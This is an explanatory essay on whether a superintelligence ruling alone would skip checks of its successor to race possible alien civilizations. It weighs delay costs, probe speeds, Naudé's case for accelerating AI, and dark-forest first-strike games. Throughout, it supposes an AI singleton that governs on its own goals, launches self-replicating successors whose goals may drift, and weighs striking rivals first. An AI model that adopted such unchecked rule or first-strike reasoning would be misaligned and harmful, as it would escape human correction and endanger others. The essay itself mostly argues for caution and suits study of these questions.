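# Whether fear of alien rivals would push a lone superintelligence to trade safety for speed

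## What a lone superintelligence could still lose, and two ways it could hurry

A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at practically everything). A superintelligence that ruled alone would have no rival on Earth to race, but it might still expect very distant civilizations to be spreading from galaxy to galaxy. Writers on space settlement have argued both that a civilization can wait until expansion is safe and that it should expand before others take what it could have had.

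Suppose the singleton has designed a successor to run its probes and govern whatever they settle. The design looks sound. The singleton could spend a thousand years checking it, or launch this year because somebody in another galaxy may already have launched. Launching now would send out any flaw the check would have caught with every probe, but waiting could let others occupy some galaxies first.

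Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice. Most of the relevant arguments concern humanity or civilizations in general, and they come from a small circle. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) cites Jay Olson, Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, whose names recur throughout the subject. Olson mentions superintelligence in *Capturing the cosmos* but sets it aside, since he thinks the question then becomes why anyone would use an AI to expand. That answer works for an AI that remains somebody's tool but does not cover a singleton that acts on goals of its own, so applying the arguments to a singleton takes some care.

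According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain. A world government would not meet his definition if alien civilizations were within reach of Earth. A superintelligence that is alone on its planet but has neighbours in space is therefore a singleton only in a looser sense, which is the one that matters here. Even a singleton in Bostrom's sense may not be able to prevent every threat. A Technically Exists blog post, *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), raises the possibility of threats that eliminate an agency whatever it does.

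Having no rival on Earth seems to remove the usual motive for cutting corners. In a race, a developer who would like another year of testing skips it because the competitor will not wait. Bostrom counts avoiding arms races, and a race to colonize space, among the main advantages of a singleton. It can set its own schedule, and if there are no aliens, it loses very little by waiting, about one part in five billion of its potential per year according to Ord (2020), in *The precipice*.

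Bostrom also describes the drawback that a singleton lacks the checks that exist in a world of many states. When one of those states adopts a ruinous policy, others overtake it or intervene, or its people leave.

### Mistakes that nobody else can correct

A self-inflicted catastrophe is an irreversible loss that the singleton causes by its own mistake. The clearest example is building a flawed successor. A superintelligence that wants to improve itself, or to run outposts many light years away, has to build other minds, and a new mind may pass every test and later pursue different goals.

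Distant copies are a harder version of the same problem. A copy in another galaxy has to run for a very long time, repair itself and deal with things its maker never saw, and its goals may drift. The singleton cannot supervise it, because sending a question to the nearest large galaxy and getting an answer would take about five million years. Olson estimates that if the probes are fast, seven out of eight of the galaxies they eventually reach will never be able to send a message home. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes probes that fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. In the extreme case, only two rounds of settlement separate the founders from their last descendants, which leaves few occasions for copying errors. But each copy still has to stay faithful for just as long.

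Experiments are another danger. Physicists cannot yet rule out that empty space is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If it is, a violent enough experiment might knock a small region into a lower-energy state. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, and no warning could arrive before it. Nobody knows whether it can happen or how much energy it would take.

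The singleton's makers may also have left its goals vague, or it may have reasons to reconsider them. Launching probes makes a provisional answer about those goals permanent because, as Olson remarks, it is no good changing your mind after the launch. If the singleton discovers after 900 years of deliberation that it had misunderstood its purpose, it has lost very little as long as it hasn't launched the probes.

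Expansion protects against some disasters. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst threatens a civilization around a few stars but not one spread across a galaxy. However, if a disaster can spread, as vacuum decay or a hostile self-replicating machine could, each settled system adds a place where it can start. If each system has an independent chance *p* per year of starting one, the chance that at least one of *N* systems does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With an illustrative *p* of one in a trillion, a single system would go a trillion years on average before starting one. If all of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars were settled, the chance would be about 22% every year.

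That sum depends heavily on the copies being independent. If all the copies follow a sound rule against dangerous experiments, adding more of them adds no risk from that source. If they share a blind spot, they may all make the same mistake. Drift puts the singleton between these cases, with billions of systems each making its own decisions, and there the multiplication applies in full. Much of the safety of a large expansion therefore depends on work the singleton has to finish before the first launch.

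### How much there is to reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion carries distant galaxies apart. Cosmologists keep track of them with comoving distance, which divides out the expansion: galaxies that move apart only because space stretches keep the same comoving distance for ever. One can picture the galaxies as points on a fixed grid. On that grid a ray of light slows down, because each square takes longer to cross as space stretches. If *a*(*t*) is the scale of space relative to today, light released now covers a total comoving distance of

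*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from now to the infinite future.

In the standard cosmological model, *a*(*t*) eventually grows exponentially, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years, so the total distance is finite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius is the reachable universe at its largest, which Ord calls the "affectable universe", and a probe slower than light can reach only part of it. The sphere contains under 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed its edge, which cosmologists call the event horizon.

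A later launch can reach fewer galaxies because the sphere shrinks on the grid over time. Light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually have covered 62.9 billion light years. In about 150 billion years, Ord calculates, nothing will be reachable outside the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it by gravity. All of this assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that a different cosmology would require a new analysis.

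The horizon also limits what can reach us, so a vacuum-decay bubble or a rival's probe that starts today from more than 16.5 billion light years away will never arrive here. The rival could still compete for galaxies, though. Two civilizations that start now, 20 billion light years apart, can never reach each other's homes, but both can reach the galaxies halfway between them.

### Six hours of sunlight

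Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether expansion on this scale is feasible. Their probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds what it needs from local material and makes more probes. Fixed launchers such as coilguns launch the probe at full speed, so it carries fuel only for braking.

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, built from Mercury. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Miners turn rock into collectors, which power more mining. Because this growth is exponential, taking the planet apart takes 31 years. The swarm captures a third of the Sun's output, and the launchers waste half of that. The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's results for three braking engines, with distances converted to light years.

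| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Time to gather the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six-hour figure therefore applies to the fusion design, and "every reachable galaxy" means every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed. The figure also depends on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, the upper bound Armstrong and Sandberg take from a 1980 design, the fusion launch would need 11,400 years of sunlight. They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they suppose, even getting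 beyond the Local Group would become difficult.

It is an existence proof rather than a schedule. Even so, 11,400 years is short compared with a flight of billions of years. With the lighter design, a singleton that had the technology could launch within decades of deciding to, and a thousand-year safety check would be by far the longest step before launch.

### The Fermi question

If a civilization from Earth could do this, so could others, and many of them would have had a long head start. The Fermi question, often called the Fermi paradox, is why we don't see any aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg note that even if only one star in a billion gave rise to intelligence, the Milky Way would have produced hundreds of intelligent species. Even with fairly slow ships, a species could settle the galaxy's disk in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old.

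The puzzle is harder if probes can travel between galaxies. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from about 2.6 million galaxies, and those that set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached it from 388 million.

Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, in which case the singleton may have nobody to race. Perhaps civilizations tend to destroy themselves before they expand, in which case the thing to fear is self-destruction. Technology may also reach its limits well below what Armstrong and Sandberg assume, or alien probes may already be here but hiding. Even if the sky looks empty, a distant civilization could have launched recently, since the light of that event would still be on its way. The "grabby aliens" model of Hanson and his co-authors is the best-known attempt to estimate how far off such rivals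 might be.

### Leaving earlier and travelling faster

A singleton that takes rivals seriously can hurry in two ways. It can leave earlier, by cutting the thousand years of checking to a hundred or to none, or it can keep its departure date and travel faster.

Over long distances, speed is worth far more. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a probe that leaves now at speed *v*₁ with one that leaves after a delay *d* at a higher speed *v*₂. Over a distance *L*, the later probe arrives first if

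*L* (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

Over a billion light years at 80% of light speed, ignoring the expansion of space, a probe delayed by a thousand years still arrives sooner if the delay raises its speed by more than about 0.64 millionths of the speed of light. Olson gives the example of two competitors from Earth, one travelling at 50% of light speed and the other at 51%. The faster one reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years ahead, so a head start of a century or a millennium hardly matters. Waiting helps in this way only if it produces a faster probe, but engineers can work on engines while others check the successor.

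The two kinds of hurry also carry different risks. Starting earlier leaves less time for checking, which raises the chance of a flawed successor or of goals that the singleton later regrets. Higher speed mainly creates problems for the probes. With fusion braking, a 30-gram payload needs a probe of about 20 kg at half the speed of light, 13.6 tonnes at 80% and over a billion tonnes at 99%, which is why the fastest design in the table uses antimatter. Collisions with dust grains also do more damage at higher speeds. Higher speed would threaten the whole civilization only if reaching it required a dangerous experiment or led the singleton to skip its other checks.

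A singleton can offset the risk of losing probes by launching more of them. In Armstrong and Sandberg's worst case, at 99% of light speed and the greatest distance, only about one probe in 31 survives the dust. They send 40 to each galaxy to "guarantee" an arrival, but their figures imply about a 27% chance that none gets through. Sending about 140 would cut that chance to 1% and raise the energy for the whole launch from 2.3 hours of sunlight to about eight. Sandberg observes that competitors who have reached the limit of speed may even choose to launch probes with a fairly high chance of failure. That can be a reasonable gamble when probes take so little energy to launch.

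A flaw in the successor's goals puts the whole civilization at risk, and spare probes don't reduce that risk. All 140 probes carry the same flaw, and the more of them arrive, the more of the reachable universe ends up governed by a successor with flawed goals.

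## The case for patience

If the singleton spends a thousand years looking for flaws in its successor, it expands a thousand years later than it could have. Defenders of patience think the resulting losses are tiny compared with everything that remains afterwards. Their case depends on this comparison, because the losses sound enormous on their own.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, opens with an apparent argument for haste, which is that stars are giving off energy nobody uses. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars, and that computers around each one could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. A century's delay would then mean losing about 10³⁸ human lives,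 or 10²⁹ per second. Anyone who doubts that simulations count can use his lower estimate of ten billion biological humans around each star, which still implies a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second of delay.

But galaxies last for billions of years, and Bostrom thinks people can realistically change the date of expansion by only years or decades. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should therefore care far more about whether expansion happens than about when. Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing what a civilization could become. He calculates that cutting this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

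That exchange rate implies a delay cost, *k*, the fraction of its eventual territory (or of the value it could get from that territory) that a civilization loses for each year it postpones expansion. If 10 million years cost as much as one percentage point, then

*k* = 0.01 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ per year,

or one billionth. A civilization would lose out at this rate if its resources lasted a billion years and went to waste evenly. Since galaxies last longer than that, a billionth is the upper end of what his argument implies.

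Now suppose the singleton has a chance *p* of expanding without a self-inflicted catastrophe, and *T* years of checking would raise that chance by Δ*p*. For small changes, waiting pays if

Δ*p* / *p* > *kT*.

For a thousand-year check, *kT* is one millionth. If the singleton is already nearly certain that the design is sound, the check is worth the delay as long as it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than one in a million. If the singleton thinks the design is as likely to be flawed as sound, a reduction of more than one in two million is enough. Few engineers would claim to know that a new kind of mind is safe to one part in a million, so the check seems worthwhile.

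The inequality leaves out anything that might destroy the singleton while it waits. If the chance of that were one in 100 million each year (a made-up figure), it would be ten times Bostrom's yearly loss from delay, and the thousand-year check would have to reduce the risk by about one in 90,000 to be worthwhile. That is still a small reduction. But a singleton planning a very long wait should worry more about surviving it than about the galaxies it is missing.

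Waiting also stops being worthwhile once further checks find nothing. If the singleton has run every test it can think of after 500 years, waiting another year loses a billionth for no benefit.

Bostrom makes an exception for "person-affecting" views, on which a civilization has duties mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if potential people never exist. On such a view delay can be terrible, because people alive today may die before technology could have saved them, so a utilitarian who holds it has to weigh speed against safety. But this gives a singleton less reason to launch probes than it might seem, because people alive today first need medicine that stops ageing, and a superintelligence might develop that at home while the successor is still under review.

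### What slips out of reach

Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. This is a fifth of Bostrom's figure, but it measures a different loss. Bostrom counts resources that go to waste during the delay, whereas Ord counts galaxies that the delay puts out of reach. The reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The table gives Ord's figures for longer delays.

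| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

These shares hardly depend on how fast the probes travel, as long as they keep up a steady speed of at least 2% of light speed. In *The precipice*, Ord uses the same fraction to argue against what he calls a "grand strategy of haste". He reckons a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves any of three things by one part in five billion: the speed of the ships, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what the civilization does in each galaxy it reaches. His threshold for speed is higher than it needs to be. A probe at a steady fraction *f* of light speed reaches *f* times as far as light would, so one part in 16.5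 billion of extra speed makes up for the year.

A civilization that waits suffers both kinds of loss, which would bring the total to about 1.2 billionths a year. But Ord also gives a reason to think Bostrom's part is too high. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can convert 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilization that could get energy this way would lose little by failing to collect starlight. For a singleton with that technology, Ord's figure is probably closer to the truth, and it would lose about one part in five million during the thousand-year check.

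### If dark energy is fading

Those figures assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space accelerate, has a constant density. This corresponds to *w* = −1, where *w* is dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. Ord also considers other values. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable, so the situation is roughly the same. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit to how far a probe can get. If *w* is below −1, space eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", and any civilization has much less time.

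Since 2024, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, have suggested that *w* is changing. Astronomers use DESI to map galaxies and find a preferred distance between them, which sound waves in the early universe left behind. They use this distance, about 500 million light years today, as a ruler, measuring its apparent size at different distances from Earth to work out how fast space was expanding at different times.

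Tada and Terada (2024), in *Quintessential interpretation of the evolving dark energy in light of DESI*, report that DESI's first year of data, combined with measurements of supernovae and of the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang), favours dark energy that changes over time. The strength of the evidence is 2.5, 3.5 or 3.9 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue. Chance alone produces a three-sigma result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want five sigma before they claim a discovery. With three years of data, *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) finds 3.1 sigma from DESI and the microwave background alone, and no combination of datasets exceeds 4.2.

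Cosmologists disagree about whether to believe the evidence that dark energy is fading. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced" by the result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge tells him that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more certain their interpretation is wrong.

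The supernova data may be part of the problem. Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee found that one supernova catalogue and the DESI data imply inconsistent distances, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики*. When they allowed for the mismatch, the signal weakened and a constant dark energy fitted again. But UA.News' *Analysis of 2,884 supernovae points to changing dark energy* reports that a new compilation also departs from the standard model, though in a somewhat different direction. The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). DESI's full five-year analysis should arrive in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

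If the signal is real, what happens to the delay cost? DESI's analysts fit the data with a simple formula in which *w* changes steadily as space grows:

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the scale of space relative to today. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) gives the best-fitting values as roughly *w*₀ = −0.7 and *w*ₐ = −1. Running the formula forwards with these values, acceleration ends when space has stretched by a little over a quarter, in something like four billion years. After that, everything depends on what dark energy does next, and Tada and Terada describe several possibilities.

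The expansion of the universe might keep slowing for ever. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that a future event horizon exists only in an accelerating universe, so no galaxy would ever become unreachable. The loss that Ord attributes to delay would then fall to zero, leaving only the waste that Bostrom describes. Alternatively, acceleration might resume with less dark energy. The horizon would then be further away than in the standard model, and the loss from each year of delay would be less than one part in five billion.

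In the most dramatic case, space starts to contract and ends in a "big crunch". That would set a deadline, but if the deadline is very distant, a year's delay loses little. If a civilization's reach is proportional to the time it has left, its territory is proportional to the cube of that time. With a crunch 20 billion years away, a one-year delay would then lose about one part in seven billion of that territory. For the loss to reach one part in a million, the crunch would have to come within about three million years, and nothing in the DESI results suggests that.

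All of this extends the formula well beyond the data, as Tada and Terada emphasize. Taken literally, the formula makes dark energy appear suddenly and then disappear, with humans living shortly afterwards, and *ΛCDM* (2025) calls its behaviour surprising. DESI's results are therefore a weak guide to the far future. But a superintelligence that spent a thousand years checking would lose little in any of the futures they suggest.

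A singleton's worries could change if the cosmic horizon disappeared. Ord observes that a civilization would still not get unlimited territory, because it would eventually run into other expanding civilizations on every side, however rare they are. Its share of the universe would then depend on its rivals, including the most distant ones, which the horizon would no longer keep away.

### Speed against an early start

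Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts show that a launch delay matters far less than travel speed. By Ord's percentages, delaying the fusion launch by a million years would lose about 150,000 of the 762 million galaxies it could reach. Switching to antimatter would raise the speed from 80% to 99% of light speed and the number of reachable galaxies to 4.13 billion.

A singleton that had only fusion engines today could wait ten billion years for antimatter, lose 80% of the 4.13 billion galaxies, and still end up with slightly more than if it had left at once. The comparison is rough, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast while Ord's hold a constant speed, but ten billion years is far longer than anyone expects an engine to take to develop.

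Speed matters so much because the flights are so long. Launching a probe a million years early gets it there at most a million years sooner, but a faster probe gains on a slower one in every year of a journey that lasts billions. A civilization without rivals should therefore take its time before launching and then go as fast as it can.

The condition that Sandberg gives for waiting, *L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*, puts numbers on this. With distances in light years and speeds as fractions of light speed, a small gain Δ*v* repays a delay of *d* years if

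Δ*v* > *d v*² / *L*.

On a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, a ship can make up for leaving a year late by travelling faster by one billionth of light speed. At half the speed of light, a quarter of that gain is enough. The next table shows how fast a later ship would have to travel to catch one moving at 80% of light speed, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Distance | Speed needed after a 1,000-year delay | Speed needed after a million-year delay |
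|---|---|---|
| 100,000 light years (across the Milky Way) | 80.6% | impossible |
| 2.5 million light years (nearest large galaxy) | 80.03% | impossible |
| 50 million light years (Virgo cluster) | 80.001% | 81.3% |
| 1 billion light years | 80.00006% | 80.06% |

The impossible entries would require a ship to travel faster than light. A ship at 80% of light speed takes 1.25 years to cover a light year and light takes one year, so a later ship can make up at most a quarter of a year per light year. A ship that leaves a thousand years later therefore can't catch up within 4,000 light years of home. The advantage of an early start is decisive near home but shrinks to almost nothing at great distances.

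The objection that others may launch first is strongest when many groups share a planet. The first group to leave gets the nearby stars and may be able to stop later ships from passing. It can also hope to copy a faster engine after another group develops one. Each group therefore has a reason to go early, even if all of them would do better by waiting. A singleton doesn't face this local competition because nobody else at home can launch. Sandberg's two groups start from the same place at the same time, so his analysis doesn't directly apply to rivals in other galaxies. How much more a singleton would lose by delaying because of those rivals depends on how far away they are.

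A singleton might also be tempted to send slow probes now and faster ones later. If it launched probes at 80% of light speed, discovered a flaw in the successor, and sent corrected probes at 99% a thousand years after the first launch, the corrected probes would overtake the flawed ones about 4,200 light years out, and everything beyond that would seem to be safe.

Sending faster probes to overtake the flawed ones would be a poor recovery plan. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because the occupants can destroy its resources before giving them up. The flawed copies would keep every star they had reached, all of them close to home, and could use the energy there to launch faster probes too. If the flawed probes had left at the highest speed physics allows, nothing could catch them.

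### Gathering resources first

A civilization that waits at home has only the resources of one star. If it spread to other stars, it would have more energy for its ships and more material for experiments and computers, so it might develop better engines sooner. That seems to be a reason to start expanding straight away.

In Sandberg's energy example, two groups from the same solar system want to reach a destination 200 light years away, and both can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. The first has 80% of a solar system's resources. It launches immediately at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed, so it would take 361 years if it also left immediately.

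Instead, the second group begins by settling the stars around it, where each cubic light year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of material. Because the settled region is a growing ball, the available energy increases with the cube of the time spent gathering. If the group gathers for *t* years and can then travel at speed *v*(*t*), it arrives after

*T*(*t*) = *t* + *L* / *v*(*t*).

After about 12 years, the ball is 6.6 light years in radius and contains roughly five solar systems' worth of material, enough to send the ships at about 99% of light speed. The crossing takes 202 years, so the group arrives after 214 years, 26 years ahead of its richer competitor. The group loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, because it has too little energy, or for more than 40, because even light needs 200 years for the trip.

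The example leaves out the time it takes to put a new star system to use. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate of about 40 years, which would erase the advantage across a distance of 200 light years but hardly matter across millions. He also notes that the first group has made a serious strategic mistake. With its faster ships, it could have claimed the same nearby stars and then launched from them, and the group with more resources wins if neither side surprises the other.

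A singleton can delay expanding to other galaxies and stay active in the meantime. It could even settle the whole Milky Way first. Crossing 100,000 light years at 80% of light speed takes 125,000 years, and at Ord's rate a delay that long would put about one part in 40,000 of the reachable galaxies out of reach. That is over a hundred times the loss from the thousand-year check, but a modest improvement in speed would make up for it.

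It probably wouldn't need to go that far. The radius of the region a civilization has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy it puts into each ship. One solar system can supply ships at 87% of light speed. By Sandberg's calculation, even the most extreme speed he considers, at which collisions with the microwave background start creating new particles, needs a region only 464 times as wide as the one that supplies those ships.

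Research is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how much material it would take to discover a better engine. But distant galaxies can't help much. A result from a laboratory in the nearest large galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach home, on top of the time it took to get there.

Nearby outposts bring back some of the danger the singleton was waiting to avoid, because each needs machines that can work unsupervised for years. But a message to a star six light years away gets a reply in 12 years rather than millions. The singleton could test its successor there on a small scale and would have some chance of correcting a mistake before it spread.

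### When nobody can go faster

Waiting for a better engine no longer helps once engines reach the limits set by dust, radiation and physics. Below those limits, a group with fewer resources can put its energy into fewer, faster ships and try to win a handful of valuable targets. A group with more resources could win those targets by doing the same if it learned of the plan, so Sandberg expects secrecy and unpredictable choices of target to matter.

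At the limit, extra energy no longer adds speed, and launching becomes a gamble that one's own ship survives the trip and the other side's doesn't. Sandberg compares such ships to "lottery tickets", with the poorer group's chance of winning equal to its resources divided by the richer group's. A group with 20% of a solar system would win about one time in four against a group with 80%. The richer group can settle the safe targets and force the poorer one to gamble on the rest, and both have more reason to launch first.

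This exception matters for a superintelligence because it might reach the limits of engineering soon after it takes control. After that, waiting another century would not make its ships any faster, so Sandberg's condition would give it no reason to wait. It would have to decide by Bostrom's comparison alone, weighing what it would lose by waiting another year against the chance that more checking would still find something wrong with the successor.

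## The case for haste

Bostrom and Ord calculate the losses from delay as though no other civilization wanted the galaxies. The case for haste starts from the possibility that one does. If so, a civilization that spends a thousand years checking its successor might lose more than the few thousand galaxies that move out of reach in that time, and might even lose its home.

The economist Wim Naudé makes the fullest version of this case in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In what he calls a thought experiment, he argues that humanity should build advanced AI sooner, as a precaution against AIs that others have built. His advice is for humans who don't yet have a superintelligence, so applying it to a singleton that already exists extends his argument.

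### Why aliens would probably be machines

Naudé relies on the Copernican principle, which assumes that Earth's place in the universe is not special. He expects AI on Earth to learn to improve itself, become superintelligent soon afterwards, and become a singleton within another forty years. Perhaps millions of years later, it could spread through the galaxy. If this path is typical, AIs elsewhere may have started on it hundreds of millions of years earlier. Any advanced civilization that humans meet would therefore probably be an AI. Even if humans had learned to give their own AI the right goals, they would have no obvious way to give those goals to an alien one.

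This describes what advanced aliens would be like if they existed, but doesn't show whether they do. Naudé supposes that intelligent life arises on 1% of suitable planets, which would give billions of civilizations. Nobody knows the real percentage, and he later explains that the lack of any sign of aliens could mean it is tiny.

### Colonizing in self-defence

Naudé thinks civilizations face a "galactic colonization imperative" for three reasons. The first is that natural selection may favour civilizations that expand. The second is Bostrom's moral argument that delay wastes lives, although Bostrom put safety first. The third is self-defence, which Naudé takes from *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017).

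In the passage Naudé quotes, Miller and Felton imagine a peaceful species that does not want to leave its home system. It should still realize that evolution could produce an imperialistic or genocidal species on a distant planet. If the peaceful species stays home, others may take the resources around it and eventually overcome it. "Colonizing one's neighborhood, therefore, might be a prudent means of self-defense," they conclude.

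This argument applies to almost any goal. Even a superintelligence that wanted only to run one solar system undisturbed would have a reason to occupy others. The argument also holds if most aliens are not aggressive. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) points out that a single civilization with the urge to expand could fill a galaxy, whatever the others preferred.

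But Miller and Felton recommend colonizing the neighbourhood, which a singleton could do without sending an unchecked successor to other galaxies. It could settle nearby stars with machines it can still supervise and build defences there while it spends a thousand years working on the successor. Naudé himself expects civilizations to put off expanding until they are rich and advanced enough, since Sandberg found that the group with more resources pre-empts the other.

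Naudé advises humanity to accelerate AI, keep the economy growing and put more effort into the Fermi question. *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), an article in the newspaper Daily Maverick, similarly warns that halting AI development could leave humanity defenceless against an alien AI.

According to Naudé, humanity without advanced AI may eventually be destroyed by an alien AI, whereas with AI it has at least a small chance of survival. This argument compares building AI with never building it, which is a different choice from whether to build it now or in a century. Naudé cites an estimate by Hanson that humans should meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. A century is one five-millionth of that time, so by this estimate there is hardly any reason to hurry. The case for accelerating AI would be much stronger if the aliens were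 already nearby.

### The dark forest game

Naudé's other argument is that an alien AI might strike first. It comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations are like armed hunters in a dark wood who shoot anyone they find. The first premise, the "suspicion chain", is that no civilization can be certain of another's intentions, and the distances between them make it hard to settle doubts by talking. The second, the "technology explosion", is that a civilization that looks weak today might suddenly leap ahead.

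Naudé describes two games between Earth and an imagined civilization at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast its presence. If it does, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. In the second, the aliens have already found Earth and can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth then has the same choice.

The table gives the payoffs, where *L* is the loss a civilization suffers if the other destroys it and *g* is the gain from removing a possible threat.

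| What happens | Earth's payoff | Aliens' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **First game:** Earth stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Earth broadcasts, and the aliens reply or stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Earth broadcasts, and the aliens strike | −*L* | *g* |
| **Second game:** the aliens strike | −*L* | *g* |
| The aliens do nothing, and Earth strikes | *g* | −*L* |
| Neither side strikes | 0 | 0 |

Solving such a game begins with the last move. In the first game, the aliens get *g* if they strike and nothing otherwise, so they strike anyone who broadcasts. Earth foresees this and stays silent. In the second game, Earth would strike if it had the chance, because striking gets it *g*. The aliens foresee this and strike first. They would do so even if they expected Earth to leave them alone, because *g* is better than nothing.

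### Why striking first looks so good

Naudé describes the gain *g* as the value of averting a possible attack by Earth. But the second game already includes that attack as one of Earth's moves, so the aliens' payoff counts the benefit of preventing it twice. If *g* is zero and a strike slightly lowers the attacker's payoff, Earth has no reason to strike when its turn comes. The aliens can work this out, so neither side attacks.

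Removing a neighbour could still be worth something if the danger continues after the game's last move. But if the game has no last move, either war or peace can sustain itself, because a civilization should strike first if it expects an attack and has nothing to gain by striking if it expects peace.

It helps to put the missing risks into the calculation. Suppose a civilization thinks there is a chance *q* that its neighbour will destroy it if it does nothing. Striking would cost *c* and carry a chance *r* of fatal retaliation. Leaving out *g*, it should strike only if

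*q* > *r* + *c* / *L*.

Because the neighbour's intentions are unknown, *q* is greater than zero. It stays above zero even when the neighbour looks harmless, because the neighbour could undergo a technology explosion. Naudé's payoffs also include no penalty for striking and no chance of retaliation, so *c* and *r* are both zero. Under those assumptions, any suspicion is enough to justify an attack.

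An infinite loss doesn't by itself justify striking first. PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* presents a version of the argument in which ignoring or answering another civilization risks an infinite loss, so destroying it always looks best. But if striking might bring fatal retaliation, it risks an infinite loss too. The cost of the weapons then no longer matters, and the civilization should strike only if the chance of being attacked, *q*, is greater than the chance of fatal retaliation, *r*. If *q* is 1% and *r* is 2%, it should not strike.

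Retaliation could come from survivors or from another civilization. Naudé says a civilization would hesitate to strike because the attack might reveal its location, but his payoffs include no penalty for this. RogueAI (2019), in *Is Cooperation the Best Strategy for Alien Civs?*, summarizes a related argument by the YouTube presenter Isaac Arthur: a civilization that has found one neighbour should think others are more likely to exist, including stronger ones, and that they may be watching.

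Distance makes the game even less applicable to a singleton worried about other galaxies. If a civilization sees a neighbour at Proxima Centauri and immediately fires a weapon at 99% of light speed, the target will have had about eight and a half years to develop between emitting the light that was seen and being hit. At a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, it will have had just over two billion years. An expanding target could have spread beyond its home galaxy long before then. In that case, an attack on its home would destroy a small part of it and give the rest a reason to retaliate.

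Naudé also concedes that his arguments may reflect human biases. Humans have evolutionary reasons to see strangers as threats, but AIs have a different history and might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other. They might even have technology that lets them explore from home, with no need to conquer anything.

### Hiding while expanding

If the dark forest is real after all, the best strategy in the first game is to stay quiet, which is hard to do while taking over galaxies. According to *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), an aggressively expanding civilization should be very noticeable, because it would surround most of the stars in its galaxies with Dyson swarms.

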